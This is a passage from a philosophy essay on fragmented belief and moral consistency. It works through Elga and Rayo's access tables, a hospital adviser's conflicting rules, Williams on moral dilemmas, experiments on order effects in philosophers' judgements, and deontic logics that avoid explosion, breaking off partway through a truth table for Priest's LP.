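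They see two ways to avoid this. A defender of fragments could say that people never have a few premises and a rule together in one fragment, but then it is hard to see how anyone manages even simple reasoning. Or the defender could say that people know the rule only for particular sentences, which seems false of anyone who has taken a first course in logic.

This objection does not refute Elga and Rayo's proof, because their requirement covers only the sentences a person is attending to and never puts the general rule into a row. They could also reply that knowing the rule is a feature of the whole table, so that the student knows it because she gets each instance right when it comes up. That describes a skill well, but it is less convincing for a student who can write the rule down and explain that it applies to all sentences. The objection therefore does show that their tables cannot easily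 represent this kind of knowledge. It matters less for the adviser, who has trouble with two principles she seldom considers together, not with a long proof.

### Watson and Moriarty's bet

Elga and Rayo use a second story to show how thinking changes an access table. One of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if the following sentence is true, where S means that it is sunny and W that it is windy:

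((S and not-W) or S) and (not-(W and S) and ((S and W) or W))

The sentence is a contradiction, so the bet is certain to lose. Watson doesn't see this at first because he is attending to the whole sentence and not to its parts. Elga and Rayo prove that he can miss the contradiction and still be locally sententially coherent. In their model, he treats every sentence like the toss of a fair coin, except where the logic is already obvious to him. If he has only the whole sentence in mind, his credence in it is 1/2. He then expects to gain £45 from the bet (half of £100, minus the £5 price), so buying it looks like an excellent idea.

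Instead of deciding at once, he thinks it over.

1. He attends to "S" and "not-W", and it becomes obvious that "S and not-W" is true exactly when both of them are.
2. He attends to "S and not-W" and "S", and sees that "(S and not-W) or S" is true exactly when S is.
3. He works through "(S and W) or W" in the same way, and finds that it is true exactly when W is.
4. The remaining part, "not-(W and S)", is true only if S and W are not both true. The whole sentence therefore requires S, requires W, and forbids having both.

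At each step he conditionalizes on what has become obvious, dropping his credence in the worlds it rules out to zero and raising his credence in the rest in proportion. In the model, every row of his table changes this way, so he keeps each discovery when he turns to the next part. By the end his credence in the sentence is zero, and he declines the bet.

Elga and Rayo treat attending to part of a sentence as an action like any other, so the choice rule also covers whether Watson should think. Suppose he is sure at the start that thinking would settle whether the sentence is true. By his own credences, he has an even chance of finding it true and gaining £95, and an even chance of finding it false and keeping his money. Thinking first is therefore worth £47.50 on average, £2.50 more than buying the bet straight away, so he should do it if the effort costs him less than £2.50. Thinking actually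 saves him £5, but he can't know that until he has done it.

The same rule applies as he goes on. He could examine a new part of the sentence, go back to an old one, or enjoy a childhood memory, and he should examine the new part if it seems likely enough to teach him something. Elga and Rayo intend the rule as a standard for judging his choices, so he doesn't have to calculate all this.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that separate fragments explain such failures. A poor chess player can overlook a checkmate two moves away even though he knows where each piece can go and why each reply would fail. Schwarz points out that such players can usually combine two or three of the relevant facts, but not seven or eight. He thinks they have trouble retrieving information in the form the task requires, and that this can have many causes, such as poor indexing or information that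 is too hard to convert into that form.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks the facts are in separate stores, but an access table records only which information guides a person in each condition, not why. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) do think people have separate stores, but even they, in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, see no important difference between two databases that a person can open only one at a time and a single database of which she can reach only half. Schwarz's point about numbers is harder to answer. Elga and Rayo give Watson a perfect memory, so he can add an eighth fact to the first seven as easily as a third to the first two. Real people forget the first fact while they are looking for the eighth, as we would expect from Cherniak's account of memory. Elga and Rayo acknowledge that a realistic table would have to lose information as well as gain it.

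### The adviser's two rows

In a footnote, Elga and Rayo remark that each row could pair a credence function with a value function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A table with such rows can represent the hospital adviser's choice between one patient's £500,000 treatment and the sepsis team, which would save five people. The last two columns give the expected utility of each option.

| Choice condition | Credences | Values | Treat the patient | Keep the sepsis team |
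|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ward | The treatment would save him, and the hospital would give up the team to pay for it | 1 if this patient lives, 0 if he dies | 1 | 0 |
| In the budget meeting | The same | 1 for each person the fund saves | 17 | 21 |

She should treat the patient when she is on the ward and keep the team when she is in the meeting, and both choices maximize her expected utility. Her credences are the same in the two rows, so no fact about sepsis or hospital finance would make her two recommendations agree.

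Another possible explanation is that she wants to save as many people as possible wherever she is, but forgets on the ward where the money comes from. If her credence there that the treatment would force the hospital to cut its sepsis team is only 0.1, she expects the treatment to save one person and lose half a person on average, so she recommends it. She would change her mind if that credence rose above 0.2. A colleague could find out which explanation is right by reminding her at the bedside what the hospital would have to cut. Her rows differed in information if she then advises against the treatment, and probably differ in values if she replies that this is no time to discuss it.

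If she has no ranking on the ward, her row there could contain a set of credence and value pairs, as Elga and Rayo suggest for someone whose attitudes are indeterminate. One value function in the set might count only the patient and another everyone.

Aaron Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, would object that none of this explains anything. Fragment theorists hold that people act on a belief when the fragment that contains it is active. But Norby argues that a fragment's being active just means that the person is disposed to act on the beliefs in it. The theory then reduces to the claim that people act on a belief when they are disposed to act on it. Adding the conditions under which people use particular beliefs would make the theory informative, but those conditions would then explain people's actions without any need for fragments.

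The danger is greatest when there are many rows, because a table with a separate row for each decision could fit any behaviour. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, reply that the rows should be fine enough to capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible and coarse enough to describe them systematically. A table that fits the adviser's last fifty decisions with two rows gives us a basis for predicting the fifty-first, but a table that needs fifty rows does not.

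Norby could grant this and say that "she ignores cost on the ward" makes the same prediction without mentioning fragments. I think the fragment theorist must also claim that several attitudes change together. Perhaps when the adviser stops thinking about cost, she also stops recalling the sepsis figures and starts to see the finance director as an intruder. If attitudes change together like this, we can learn something about the others by observing one. But Norby gives a reason to doubt that they do. A picture of an octopus can remind someone of facts about octopuses without reminding her of anything about spiders, even if her memories of all animals belong to the same psychological system.

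Bendaña and Mandelbaum offer experimental evidence for fragments. If a dog learns in one room that a bell means food, and then unlearns it in another, it will salivate at the bell again on returning to the first room. Similar effects occur in people, and they have persisted through as many as 160 trials of unlearning. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that the later training never changed the fragment that belongs to the first room. The experiments are good evidence that surroundings affect what an animal recalls, but weaker evidence for bundles of beliefs, since they show the return of only one association rather than a whole outlook.

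### What brings the rows together

Something might make the adviser consider both of her rules at once. For example, a colleague on the ward might ask her which budget she would cut to pay for the treatment, or a patient's relative might turn up at the budget meeting. The outcome depends on how her rows differ.

If two fragments differ only in information, updating both on the same facts will make them more alike. Egan notes that if people always updated every fragment this way, their fragments would gradually merge, but he thinks people often update only some of them. In his comments he says that requiring Watson to update all his rows is too demanding, because updating the active row is enough to save him from the bet. Elga and Rayo allow that a more general model would probably leave some rows unchanged.

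If her rows differ in values, conditionalizing will not reconcile them, because it changes only credences. She can see clearly that her two rules conflict and still have two value functions. She then has to revise at least one of them. Elga and Rayo's theory can explain how she discovers the conflict, but it contains no rule for making that revision.

Even if she agrees on a sensible new rule in the meeting room, the experiments on unlearning suggest that her old response could return when she is next at a bedside. She would be wise to rehearse the new rule on the ward, where she will need it.

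Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on which row is active when she considers it. By her values in the budget meeting, ten hours of discussion that might give her and her colleagues a common rule would be worthwhile. By her values on the ward, the strangers it would save count for nothing, and the discussion would take her away from the patient in front of her. The choice rule therefore recommends the discussion when she is in the budget meeting but forbids it when she is on the ward. Elga and Rayo say that rationality often requires people to think in ways that make their minds more unified. This is true of Watson, who wants to keep his money in every row, but it may be true only some of the time for someone with divided values.

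### Describing a divided mind and approving of it

In his comments, Egan describes a person who decides to eat a piece of cake while thinking only about how delicious it is. She cares about her health too, but it does not come to mind. Eating the cake maximizes expected utility by the values in her active row, so the choice rule permits it. Egan thinks she has still gone wrong by applying the wrong values. Similarly, a father who works through the afternoon because he has forgotten his promise to collect his children from school may be making the best choice given what he has in mind, but he ought to have remembered the promise.

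A choice can therefore be right relative to the active row even when a different row should have been active. Sometimes it is fine for information to stay inactive. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore does not need her knowledge of New Brunswick's streets, though she would do badly if she could recall only the wrong city. The adviser's case is harder because whether she should be thinking about cost on the ward is a moral question, and it cannot be settled by checking that each row is coherent.

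Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim that people automatically try to remove contradictions within a fragment but often leave contradictions between fragments alone. If they are right, we know where people are likely to overlook a conflict. But a psychological claim like this can't show that they are entitled to overlook it, just as the fact that people forget promises doesn't show that they may break them.

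A worry about triviality similar to Norby's also arises when local coherence is proposed as a standard. If every way of dividing up a life were acceptable, nobody could fail, since each decision could be treated as its own domain. The judge whose sentences for theft depend on the day could plead that she is consistent on Mondays and consistent on Tuesdays. A defender of local coherence therefore needs a reason for separating bedside care from budgeting that would not equally justify separating Mondays from Tuesdays, and it is not enough that someone's mind happens to divide there.

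## Whether morality demands consistency across domains

Only a moral argument could justify the division between the hospital adviser's two practices. Some philosophers think morality requires less consistency than ordinary belief does, and others think it requires more. The first group is right that two obligations can conflict without either being a mistake, and the second is right that two cases call for the same verdict unless they differ in some relevant way.

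### Conflicts of obligation

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for genuine conflicts of obligation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*. Bernard Williams challenged this in *Ethical consistency* (1965), which compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. If a man believes that the last train leaves at six and that no train leaves after five, noticing the clash gives him a reason to think one belief is false. When he finds out which, he drops it and does not miss it. A woman who wants to live by the sea and also near her sister inland may still want both after she sees that she can't have both, and may miss the sea after moving inland.

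Williams thought moral conflicts were more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. Suppose a doctor has promised to sit with both Mr Shah and Mrs Cole through the same night. If she sits with Mr Shah, she still fails to meet an obligation to Mrs Cole. She regrets breaking that promise and owes Mrs Cole's family an explanation. Philosophers call this regret and the duty to explain a moral remainder.

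However, regret does not prove that the broken promise was still binding. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that a person who did the right thing may owe an apology without having done wrong. Fives (2024) argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that a better one defeated. This dispute matters little to whether the doctor is coherent. Either she had two obligations and could meet only one, or she had one obligation that outweighed a strong reason to act otherwise. The conflict does not show in either case that she was wrong to think each promise mattered.

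Unlike the doctor, the adviser does not feel both claims at once. On the ward, she refuses to think about the five people the sepsis team would have saved, so she feels no regret about them. Williams gives a good defence of someone who recognizes two claims together and cannot satisfy both, but a weaker defence of someone who recognizes them one at a time.

### More than one kind of value

Thomas Nagel's essay *The Fragmentation of Value* (1979) gives another reason to expect conflict. The fragments in the title are kinds of value rather than parts of a mind. Nagel thought that values come from several sources: obligations to particular people, rights that everyone has, benefit to people overall, the worth of achievements such as science and art, and commitment to one's own projects.

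Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, places Nagel among the philosophers who think that no common standard ranks competing values, but that a person with practical wisdom can still see which matters more in a given case. Blum objects that if one thing is better than another, it must be better in some respect, and if there is no such respect, it is unclear what the wise person sees. He prefers Ruth Chang's approach, on which a broader value can include the competing ones. For example, a philosophy department might have to choose between a highly original candidate who knows little history and an unoriginal one who is slightly more sensitive to history. It should hire the first, who has more philosophical talent, even though originality and historical sensitivity are different values.

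Whichever of them is right, Nagel's kinds of value do not correspond to domains. On the ward alone, the adviser has to deal with obligations to one patient, another patient's right to refuse treatment, and the good of everyone who needs a bed. If having several kinds of value excused her from being coherent between the ward and the meeting, it would also excuse her from being coherent on the ward. Nagel's view is a reason to doubt that any formula will settle her hard cases, but not a reason to require coherence only within each setting.

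### Rules that could all be obeyed

Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a definition of consistency that suits a code of conduct better than a set of beliefs. Under this definition, which McConnell (1988) quotes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, a set of rules is consistent if, in some possible world, people could obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there.

The doctor's two promises conflicted only by accident, since the two patients might have been dying on different nights. The rule "keep your promises" is consistent because everyone could keep every promise in a world without such bad luck. This seems right, since we wouldn't call the rule incoherent just because two people fell ill in the same week.

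A harder case is a man who promises to sell his only house to two different buyers. He cannot keep both promises in any possible world. Yet by Marcus's definition, the rule that promises must be kept is still consistent, because there are possible worlds in which nobody makes such a pair of promises. The definition does not cover his conduct, but Marcus also thought people ought to arrange their lives and institutions so that such conflicts arise less often.

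McConnell accepts the definition but thinks that philosophers who worry about moral conflict want more than consistency. A defence lawyer must keep her client's secrets and also be candid with the court. Her code is consistent because she could do both in a world where clients never lied under oath, but she can't use it to decide what to do when her client has just lied.

The adviser's two rules are consistent by Marcus's definition, because a hospital with enough money could follow both. But her beliefs are inconsistent. She believes that cost is never a reason to withhold a life-saving treatment and also that it sometimes is, and there is no possible world in which both are true.

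Some terrible codes also pass Marcus's test. Courts could easily obey a rule that gave ten years in prison to thieves born on odd-numbered days and one year to the rest. The rule is bad because it treats like cases differently.

### Treating like cases alike

Applied to the adviser, the demand to treat like cases alike gives this argument:

1. If an act is right in one case and wrong in another, some further difference between the cases must explain why.
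2. A change of domain is not by itself such a difference.
3. The adviser judges that the hospital should spend £500,000 on a patient when she is on the ward, and that it should not when she is in the meeting. Nothing else that is relevant has changed.
4. Therefore at least one of her judgements is mistaken.

The first premise requires more than consistency requires of most ordinary beliefs. Two coin tosses can land differently without any further difference that a person could point to, but two thefts cannot differ only in that one was wrong. Someone who thinks they can has made a moral mistake, though she has not contradicted herself, since "the first theft was wrong" and "the second was not" can logically both be true.

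The premise is about verdicts, so people can treat like cases differently without violating it. If a doctor may treat either of two patients first, she can choose the older one today and the younger one tomorrow. The premise also doesn't require anyone to be able to state the difference between cases they judge differently. An experienced nurse may be right that two patients need different handling before she can say why. But if she never finds a difference, she has some reason to doubt her judgement.

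Few people would reject the first premise. A pluralist is more likely to reject the third, because they think roles and relationships are relevant differences. A mother who feeds her own child before other hungry children is not inconsistent, because she is that child's mother. Likewise, the adviser has one role on the ward, where she speaks for one patient, and another in the meeting, where she acts for everyone the hospital serves. The pluralist can also accept the second premise, because on this view the relevant difference is the adviser's role, not the room she is in.

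The danger is that anyone who wants an exception can find a difference to justify it. Robert Nozick, in his Tanner Lectures, reports the legal scholar Mark Tushnet's argument that requiring judges to follow principles does not constrain them at all. If a judge dislikes the result of a principle that fits the earlier cases, she can always find some feature that distinguishes the present case.

Nozick's comparison between moral principles and scientific laws suggests an answer. A law, unlike a coincidence, justifies predictions about cases we have not yet seen. A moral distinction should also extend to new cases, so a person who draws one is committed to applying it in them. Suppose the adviser says that speaking for a patient entitles her to commit £500,000 to him. Then anyone who speaks for another patient in the same position is entitled to commit the same amount. Two such decisions would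 use up the whole fund and save two people instead of 21.

Her role can therefore justify arguing for the treatment but not deciding that the hospital will pay for it. Similarly, a defence lawyer may press for an acquittal that the judge ought to refuse. The pluralist is right that the adviser should say different things in the two rooms, but this doesn't justify the hospital acting inconsistently.

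The hospital could divide the adviser's two jobs between two people. McConnell argues that conflicts between people threaten moral theory less than conflicts within one person. He imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll when the only shop in town has one left. They cannot both succeed, but neither faces a dilemma, and no single person could choose for both of them. At the hospital, the board could choose for both employees, because it is responsible for both the ward and the budget. Dividing the work would therefore make each employee coherent but leave the board with the adviser's original problem.

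### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

One might expect professional ethicists to notice which cases are alike. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested one part of that expertise, whether experts' verdicts stay the same when only the order of the cases changes.

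For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they recruited philosophers with graduate degrees, academics from other fields, and people outside academia. Schwitzgebel (2013) puts the number of philosophers at about 270. Participants read several pairs of scenarios and rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. In the scenario called Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar away from five people and onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the boxcar's path. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentage of each group who rated the two acts the same:

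| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside academia | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| The 91 philosophers with a PhD and competence or specialization in ethics | 50 | 75 |

Opinions about Push hardly moved, but people who had just condemned it tended to lower their opinion of Switch to match.

Later in the questionnaire, participants judged the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers often use it to explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read Switch first, but only 46 per cent if they had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of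 scenarios, about moral luck, influenced answers in the same direction, the gap grew to 70 against 28 per cent, and among ethicists it was 62 against 29. Order did not affect whether non-philosophers accepted the doctrine. Schwitzgebel concludes that some philosophers chose a principle afterwards to justify verdicts that the order had influenced.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds this puzzling, because philosophers have known these cases for years and could repeat their old answers. She suggests that those affected may have had no settled opinion to repeat. If so, the results do not count against philosophers who have settled opinions. In *Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, Buckwalter replies that she gives no evidence for her premises.

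A second experiment bears on her suggestion. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read Switch and either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Half were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering.

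The proportion who rated Push and Switch the same rose from 24 per cent when Switch came first to 45 per cent when it came second. For Drop and Switch, it rose from 46 to 70 per cent. Order again affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. The effect was no smaller among people in the reflection group, or among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them. Among ethics specialists, equal ratings rose from 26 to 56 per cent. This was a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

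Wording had an even bigger effect. Participants chose between a safe programme and a risky one, such as saving 200 of 800 people for certain or taking a one-in-four chance of saving them all. When the first such problem they saw described the outcomes as deaths, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the risky programme, compared with 32 per cent when it described them as people saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent.

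However, the order of the cases no longer affected philosophers' acceptance of double effect, which was 59 per cent with Switch first and 62 per cent with Switch second. There is therefore better evidence that experts' verdicts on cases are unstable than that experts adjust their principles to fit those verdicts. Rini still doubts that asking people whether their opinions are stable is a good way to find out. Schwitzgebel (2015) agrees that two studies are hardly decisive, and that most philosophers may not have been affected. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested five biases and found that expert ethicists were subject to some of them but did slightly better than laypeople, as they report in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* on Daily Nous.

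Each person in these experiments saw the cases in only one order, so nobody had to contradict themselves. A philosopher who read Push first could coherently rate both acts equally bad and reject double effect, while one who read Switch first could just as coherently rate them differently and accept it. Coherence within one sitting is therefore poor evidence that someone would hold the same views on another day.

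Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspect that the wish to be consistent is part of the cause, since people adjust their second answer to fit their first. The same could happen to the adviser when she tries to reconcile her rules. If she starts with a dying patient, she may decide that budgets should ignore cost too, and if she starts with the figures, she may decide that cost should count at the bedside. She would do well to work through the problem in both orders on different days. This may not remove the effect, since reflection did not help in the experiment, but it could show her that her conclusion depends on where she began.

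### What makes a border legitimate

These arguments suggest four conditions that a border between domains should meet:

- It follows a difference that bears on what is right, such as a role or a promise, and people can describe that difference without mentioning the verdict they want.
- It applies to everyone in the same position, even when it goes against the person who drew it.
- Someone thinking about both domains together would accept it, whichever she considered first.
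- When a decision in one domain uses up something that the other needs, a rule determines which gives way.

The judge who sentences thieves according to the day fails the first condition. The adviser meets it, since speaking for a patient and acting for the whole hospital are different roles. But she fails the second, because the hospital could not sustain everyone who speaks for a patient doing the same. She also fails the fourth, since she has no rule for deciding which of her commitments takes priority when they conflict.

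She could resolve the conflict between her two roles without giving up either. Suppose the hospital follows the usual division of labour, in which staff decide at the meeting what to offer and provide it on the ward, but also keeps a reserve for unexpected cases. If a patient needs something the hospital does not offer, she argues for it before a panel that also hears what the hospital would have to cut. She can still refuse to weigh the patient's life against money at the bedside, because the panel does that elsewhere, but she must accept that the panel may be right to refuse her request.

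As with other inconsistencies, a limited reasoner need only settle in advance the overlaps between domains that are likely or could do serious harm, so the conditions are less strict than they may look. For example, a nurse who treats friends and patients differently may never have considered what to do when a friend becomes her patient. She needs to decide this in advance only if it is likely to happen or could do serious harm.

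A more serious problem is that an unjust border can meet most of the conditions. A slaveholding society may apply its distinction between citizens and slaves without exception and have clear rules for every dispute between them. A slaveholder may accept the distinction after thinking hard about both groups. The first condition rules the distinction out, because ancestry does not bear on whether one person may own another, but the slaveholder will say that it does. A border's form is therefore not enough to show whether it is legitimate, and people who disagree about which differences matter will also disagree about borders.

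If the panel refuses the £500,000 treatment, the adviser still has to tell the patient. She may deeply regret the refusal and feel that she owes him more than an explanation. On Williams's account, we should expect this when two real claims conflict, so her regret alone is no reason to move the boundary between the domains.

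## Logics that contain a moral contradiction

Suppose both of the doctor's promises still bind her tonight. She ought to sit with Mr Shah. She also ought to sit with Mrs Cole, which she cannot do without leaving Mr Shah alone, so it seems that she ought not to sit with him. If A stands for "the doctor sits with Mr Shah", then A and not-A are both obligatory, and in classical logic this leads to an absurdity.

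1. By aggregation, "A and not-A" is obligatory.
2. By explosion, "A and not-A" implies any statement B.
3. Whatever an obligatory thing implies is also obligatory, so B is obligatory.

In standard deontic logic, a logic of obligation and permission, two conflicting obligations imply that everything is obligatory. Logicians call this result deontic explosion. A doctor who accepts two conflicting obligations would therefore be obliged to poison the tea, even if she doesn't believe a contradiction.

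Standard deontic logic, the textbook system, rules out the conflict. In this system, an act is obligatory if the agent does it in every ideal world, and there is always at least one ideal world. The doctor cannot both sit and not sit with Mr Shah in the same world, so A and not-A cannot both be obligatory. Axiom D states that if A is obligatory, then not-A is not obligatory. Coniglio and Peron (2009), in *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm’s Paradox*, point out that D is equivalent within the system to the claim that conflicting obligations never both hold. A doctor who reports such a conflict therefore contradicts the logic.

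In *Tolerating Inconsistencies*, Mishra and Sarma (2022) set out two arguments from the logician Lou Goble that conflicts like the doctor's are impossible. The first combines aggregation with the principle that nobody is obliged to do what she cannot do. The second does not need aggregation. Sitting with Mrs Cole rules out sitting with Mr Shah, so the doctor's obligation to sit with Mrs Cole implies an obligation not to sit with Mr Shah. By D, she is then not obliged to sit with him, which contradicts the obligation created by her promise. Anyone who thinks such conflicts are real has to reject at least one principle in each argument. Williams rejected aggregation, which answers only the first argument.

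### Reasoning from consistent subsets

One family of logics keeps classical reasoning but applies it to only some of a person's obligations at a time. In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from the maximal consistent subsets of a set of premises. A subset is maximal consistent if its members could all be true together and adding any other premise from the set would make it inconsistent. These subsets resemble Lewis's fragments of belief, except that logic alone determines which premises are grouped together.

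Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte illustrate the method with a case in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*. Bob has promised John an invitation to his birthday party, and has promised Peter one too. Because John and Peter quarrel about everything, Bob has also promised his girlfriend not to invite them both. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three, so the set of promises has three maximal consistent subsets.

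| Promises in the subset | What Bob should do, according to the subset |
|---|---|
| To John and to Peter | Invite both |
| To John and to his girlfriend | Invite John and not Peter |
| To Peter and to his girlfriend | Invite Peter and not John |

We can count an obligation if it follows from at least one subset, or only if it follows from all of them. On the first standard, Bob has conflicting obligations, because "invite both" follows from the first subset and "don't invite both" follows from the other two. But no subset implies that he should burn down his house, because each one is consistent. On the second standard, the strongest conclusion about the invitations is that he should invite at least one of the two men.

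Both standards are useful. If Bob invites only John, the first standard can explain why he owes Peter an apology, since one subset still required him to invite Peter. The second standard doesn't require him to invite Peter in particular, but Bob can use it to rule out inviting nobody, which would be wrong however he resolved the conflict.

Dividing premises in this way also gives a way to measure inconsistency, which explosion had seemed to rule out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a measure that grew out of work by the Canadian logicians Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings. The level of a set of premises is the smallest number of groups it can be divided into so that each group is consistent. A consistent set has level 1, and Bob's promises have level 2. The level is the number of points of view a person needs, which may be very different from the number of contradictions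 she believes. Someone who both accepts and rejects each of a thousand unrelated principles still has level 2, because all the acceptances fit into one group and all the rejections into another.

### Smith's alternative service

Goble's logic P is simpler and drops aggregation altogether. Standard deontic logic has one collection of ideal worlds, but P allows several, one for each standard a person accepts, such as the law or a promise. An act is obligatory if, by at least one standard, the agent does it in every ideal world. The doctor's promise to Mr Shah can be one standard and her promise to Mrs Cole another. Each makes an act obligatory, but neither requires her to be in two places, so the conflict doesn't make every act obligatory. P also gives up D, but it keeps the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible and the rule that whatever a single obligation implies is obligatory.

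The standard objection to P is a case that the philosopher John Horty made famous. Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and his religion forbids him to fight. Surely he ought to perform alternative service. The two obligations don't conflict, since alternative service meets both.

In P, however, the conclusion does not follow. Smith fights and never performs alternative service in some of the law's ideal worlds, and he stays at home in some of his religion's. He therefore does not perform alternative service in all the ideal worlds of either standard. The conclusion that he must perform it follows only if the law's requirement is combined with his religion's, which is aggregation.

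Goble acknowledges the difficulty in *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas* (2013). He considers an account on which obligations come from reasons, so that the law gives Smith one reason and his religion another. Together, the two plausibly give him a reason to serve, but the account does not guarantee that reasons combine this way.

Allowing aggregation whenever two obligations are compatible is a natural repair, but it brings explosion back. Suppose the law simply orders Smith to fight, while his religion still forbids it.

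1. Smith ought not to fight. It follows that he ought to do one of two things: not fight, or burn down the post office.
2. He could meet that obligation and still obey the order to fight, by fighting and burning down the post office.
3. The two obligations are therefore compatible, so he may aggregate them, and he ought to burn down the post office.

Other restrictions have similar results. If Smith may aggregate two obligations only when it is permissible to meet both, a single conflict makes every permissible act obligatory. According to Meheus and colleagues, Goble argues that any restriction on aggregating two obligations will fail in a similar way unless it also depends on the person's other obligations.

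In *Consequences of Reasoning with Conflicting Obligations*, Nair shows that aggregation is not the only source of the problem. He compares Smith's reasoning with that of a driver who ought to stay under 50 miles per hour and infers that she ought to stay under 100. The driver moves from "A is obligatory" to "A or B is obligatory". Both inferences look sound, but together they produce explosion. If Smith ought to fight, then he ought to fight or do B. If he also ought not to fight, then by his original reasoning he ought to do B, whatever B is.

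The proof uses only two assumptions about what follows from what. Monotonicity means that adding premises never removes a conclusion, and cut means that a conclusion can be reused as a premise. Nair thinks that a logic in the strict sense must satisfy both, since the premises of a valid argument guarantee its conclusion. If so, no such logic can validate both Smith's inference and the driver's without allowing explosion. But good reasoning is not always valid in this sense. When a reliable witness tells us that John smokes, we reasonably conclude that he does, even though her word does not guarantee it.

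Nair proposes treating each premise about what Smith ought to do as something he has good reason to do, and then drawing the conclusions that follow from some maximal consistent subset of the premises. In the original case, "fight or serve" and "don't fight" are consistent, so Smith ought to serve. If the law instead orders him to fight, his premises are "fight" and "don't fight", and no consistent subset implies that he ought to burn down the post office.

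In that second case, Smith can still infer that he ought to fight or serve, but he cannot then use this conclusion as a new premise. Cut therefore fails, and it should, because a law that only orders him to fight does not support serving if fighting is ruled out, even though "fight" implies "fight or serve". A law that offered him a choice between the two would support it.

### Aggregating until a conflict appears

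Subset methods can solve Smith's problem, but their results depend on how a person has divided up her premises. Meheus and colleagues show this with the case of Johnson, who has three obligations:

- He ought to pay taxes, and to fight or perform alternative service.
- He ought neither to pay taxes nor to fight.
- He ought to pay taxes or give to charity.

The first two obligations conflict over taxes, so no consistent subset contains both. Johnson therefore cannot combine "fight or serve" with "don't fight", and it does not follow that he should serve. The second and third obligations do form a consistent subset, from which it follows that he should give to charity, although this conclusion depends on the disputed obligation not to pay taxes.

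If we split the first two obligations into four, two about taxes and two about the army, service now follows from every maximal consistent subset, and charity from only some. These results are better, but it is strange that they depend on whether Johnson joins his obligations with "and" or lists them one at a time.

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and his colleagues in Ghent developed, avoid this problem. A person using them can apply a rule until it turns out to have gone wrong, and must then withdraw the conclusions that depended on it. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses the same general idea against Williams, whose rejection of all aggregation he considers "too crude".

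The adaptive logic of Meheus and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of obligation. A prima facie obligation holds by at least one standard, as in P, while an actual obligation holds by every standard and obeys all the rules of standard deontic logic, including aggregation. Johnson may treat a prima facie obligation as actual unless his premises show that it may not be. His reasoning goes as follows:

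1. He breaks his premises down and finds that he has prima facie obligations to pay taxes, not to pay taxes, not to fight, and to fight or serve.
2. He assumes for now that the last two are actual obligations. Nothing in his premises counts against this.
3. He aggregates them and concludes that he has an actual obligation to serve.
4. He tries to treat "pay taxes" as actual too, but he also has a prima facie obligation not to pay them, so he has to withdraw it. He cannot treat "don't pay taxes" as actual either, so he does not conclude that he must give to charity.

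Now suppose that Johnson's girlfriend convinces him that he ought not to perform alternative service. He cannot meet all his obligations, because he ought to fight or perform alternative service but ought not to do either one. The logic provides no way to identify which obligation is at fault, so he must stop treating any of them as actual, and his earlier conclusion no longer follows. Monotonicity fails because adding a premise has removed a conclusion.

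Bob's three promises have the same structure. This logic leaves him with three prima facie obligations and no actual obligation to invite anyone. Meheus and colleagues say a simple extension would restore an actual obligation to invite John or Peter.

They also answer a counterexample from Horty. Suppose you ought to visit your parents and tell them you are coming, and you ought to do the same for your spouse's parents, but the two couples live too far apart for you to visit both. The logic concludes that you ought to tell both couples you are coming, which Horty thinks is plainly wrong.

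Meheus and colleagues reply that the example misstates the obligations, because you need to announce a visit only if you are going to make it. They compare it with a parent whose son and daughter are getting married on the same day in different parts of the country. The parent ought to attend each wedding and buy each couple a gift. She can't attend both weddings, but she should still buy both gifts, and their logic implies that she should.

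The reply is convincing, but it weakens their complaint about other methods. Their logic lets Johnson reason about his obligations without separating them first, but anyone who uses it must still state correctly how one obligation depends on another, and in ordinary moral life that may be the harder task.

### Statements that are both true and false

A second family of logics allows gluts, statements that are both true and false. The best known is the Logic of Paradox, or LP, which Graham Priest introduced in 1979. LP has three values: true, false, and both. "Not", "and" and "or" work as usual for statements that are only true or only false, and the table shows how they extend to gluts.

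| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true |
| true | both | false | both | true |
| true | false | false | false | true |
| both | true | both | both | true |
| both | both | both | both | both |
| both | false | both | false | both |
| false | true | true | false | true |
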